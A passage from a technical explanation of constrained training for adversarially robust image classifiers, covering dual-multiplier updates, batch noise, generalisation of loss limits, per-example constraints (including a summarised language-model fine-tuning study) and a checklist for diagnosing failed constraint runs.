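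The optimal u, however, always equals the violation, so the quadratic version is equivalent to adding β/2 times the squared violation to the objective. This replaces a hard limit with a penalty, and the user must choose β in advance. It also relaxes attainable limits whenever ν is positive. Relaxing a limit may be fine when the user picked it by feel, but it defeats the purpose when a regulator or a contract sets it.

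### Noisy batches and new data

If ν is updated after every batch, the noise in the batch losses doesn't average out near ν = 0, because clipping at zero removes the downward swings and keeps the upward ones. With a batch standard deviation of 0.09 and a true slack of 0.01, ν should be zero, but at a dual step size of 0.5 it would hover around 0.2. That is more than 0.17, the value equivalent to the usual TRADES weight. At a step size of 0.001, ν would average only about 0.0004, which is a good reason to use small steps with batch updates.

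The analysis by Elenter and colleagues allows noise in the dual update if the estimates are unbiased. Estimating the loss on a batch just used to update the weights gives a value that is too low, because the weight update fitted those images. Measuring the loss before the weight update reduces this bias within an epoch, but does not reduce the bias from training on the same images in earlier epochs.

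Even an exact average over the training set doesn't show that the constraint holds on new data. Chamon and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1, its average over that many images has a standard error of 0.03, so the measured clean loss must be at most about 0.75 to give 95% confidence that the true value is below 0.8. Limits on small groups are the hardest to meet and to check. With 100 images from a single class, the standard error is 0.1, and the measured loss must be at most about 0.64.

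Training with a tighter limit ρ builds in a margin. If ν is 1.5, lowering ρ by 0.05 raises the best robust loss by about 0.075. Anyone who uses the validation images to choose the checkpoint or the margin needs separate images for the final check.

### Averages that hide the worst examples

A network with a loss of 0.1 on 90% of images and 5.1 on the other 10% has an average loss of 0.6. It exactly meets the limit from the toy problem, even though it fails badly on a tenth of the images.

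*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) compares average and per-example constraints when fine-tuning small language models. The three tasks are refusing harmful requests, deciding when to call a software tool, and ranking passages by relevance while favouring short ones. The paper's method gives each training example its own multiplier and uses an augmented Lagrangian. The table gives the objective and the average constraint value over the worst 5% of test examples. Lower is better for both.

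| Task | Worst 5%, average constraint | Worst 5%, per-example | Objective, average constraint | Objective, per-example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage ranking | 120 | 2.4 | 42 | 8.2 |
| Tool calling | 18 | 9.4 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In the ranking task, tightening the average limit did not reduce the large violations. A larger fixed penalty reduced moderate violations, but large ones remained. In the safety task, the model trained with per-example limits refused all the unsafe test prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%, compared with 9% for other methods at the same refusal rate.

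The improvement in the worst cases is convincing, but the lower objectives need more caution. Hounie and colleagues claim them for all three tasks, but the tool-calling objective is slightly worse, and the difference is within the noise. A per-example constraint is also stricter than an average constraint at the same level, so it cannot improve the best achievable training objective. The large gains on the other two tasks must come from better optimisation or generalisation, or from different constraint levels.

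For robust image training, this approach would need 50,000 multipliers on CIFAR-10, one for each training image. The multiplier for a mislabelled image could grow indefinitely, so relaxing the constraint would be most useful for such images. New images have no multipliers, so whether their losses stay below the limit depends on generalisation. Chamon and Ribeiro's theory allows per-example constraints to fail on a small fraction of the population, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

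### A limit met only against the training attack

Constraining the robust loss adds an error that more data cannot reduce, because a weak attack underestimates that loss. Suppose the limit is 0.4, and the attack used in training finds a loss of 0.38 where a stronger attack would find 0.55. With a dual step size of 0.5, the multiplier ν falls by 0.01, which weakens the defence, when it should rise by 0.075.

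Chamon and colleagues treat the attacked images as samples from a distribution and claim guarantees only against that distribution, whether or not it contains the worst perturbations. Even this guarantee goes further than their generalisation bound supports, because the bound assumes a fixed distribution and PGD's perturbations change with the weights. They acknowledge this dependence and leave it to other work.

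A stronger attack, such as AutoAttack, can show that the network violates its limit on the robust loss, but proving that the network meets the limit requires a certified upper bound on that loss.

### Checks on a finished run

All the checks below use fixed weights, because a running average over the last epoch mixes losses from many networks. Random cropping or other augmentation can also change the loss.

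| Possible failure | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| No single network matches the dual solution | Measure the constraint on the full training set for several late checkpoints | The average meets the limit, but individual checkpoints fall far on either side |
| Unattainable limit | Train on the constrained loss alone | The lowest loss reached is above ρ, or ν never stops rising |
| Hidden relaxation | Report u next to ρ | The network meets ρ + u but not ρ |
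| Batch noise | Compare ν and the batch losses with the full training average | ν stays positive although the full average has slack |
| Poor generalisation | Compute an upper confidence limit on unused images | The training loss is below ρ, but the confidence limit is above it |
| Hidden bad cases | List losses by class and average the worst 5% | The overall average is below ρ, but some groups are far above it |
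| Weak training attack | Attack the final network with more steps, restarts and other losses | The robust loss rises above its limit |

A network can pass every check and still be much less robust than the constraint allows. If a feasible network minimises the Lagrangian, its robust loss exceeds the constrained optimum by at most ν times the remaining slack, so a large product is a warning. But it doesn't prove that a better feasible network exists. For A at ν = 1.5, the product is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, the whole duality gap, although A is the best feasible network. A small product is reassuring only if training came close to the global minimum of the Lagrangian.
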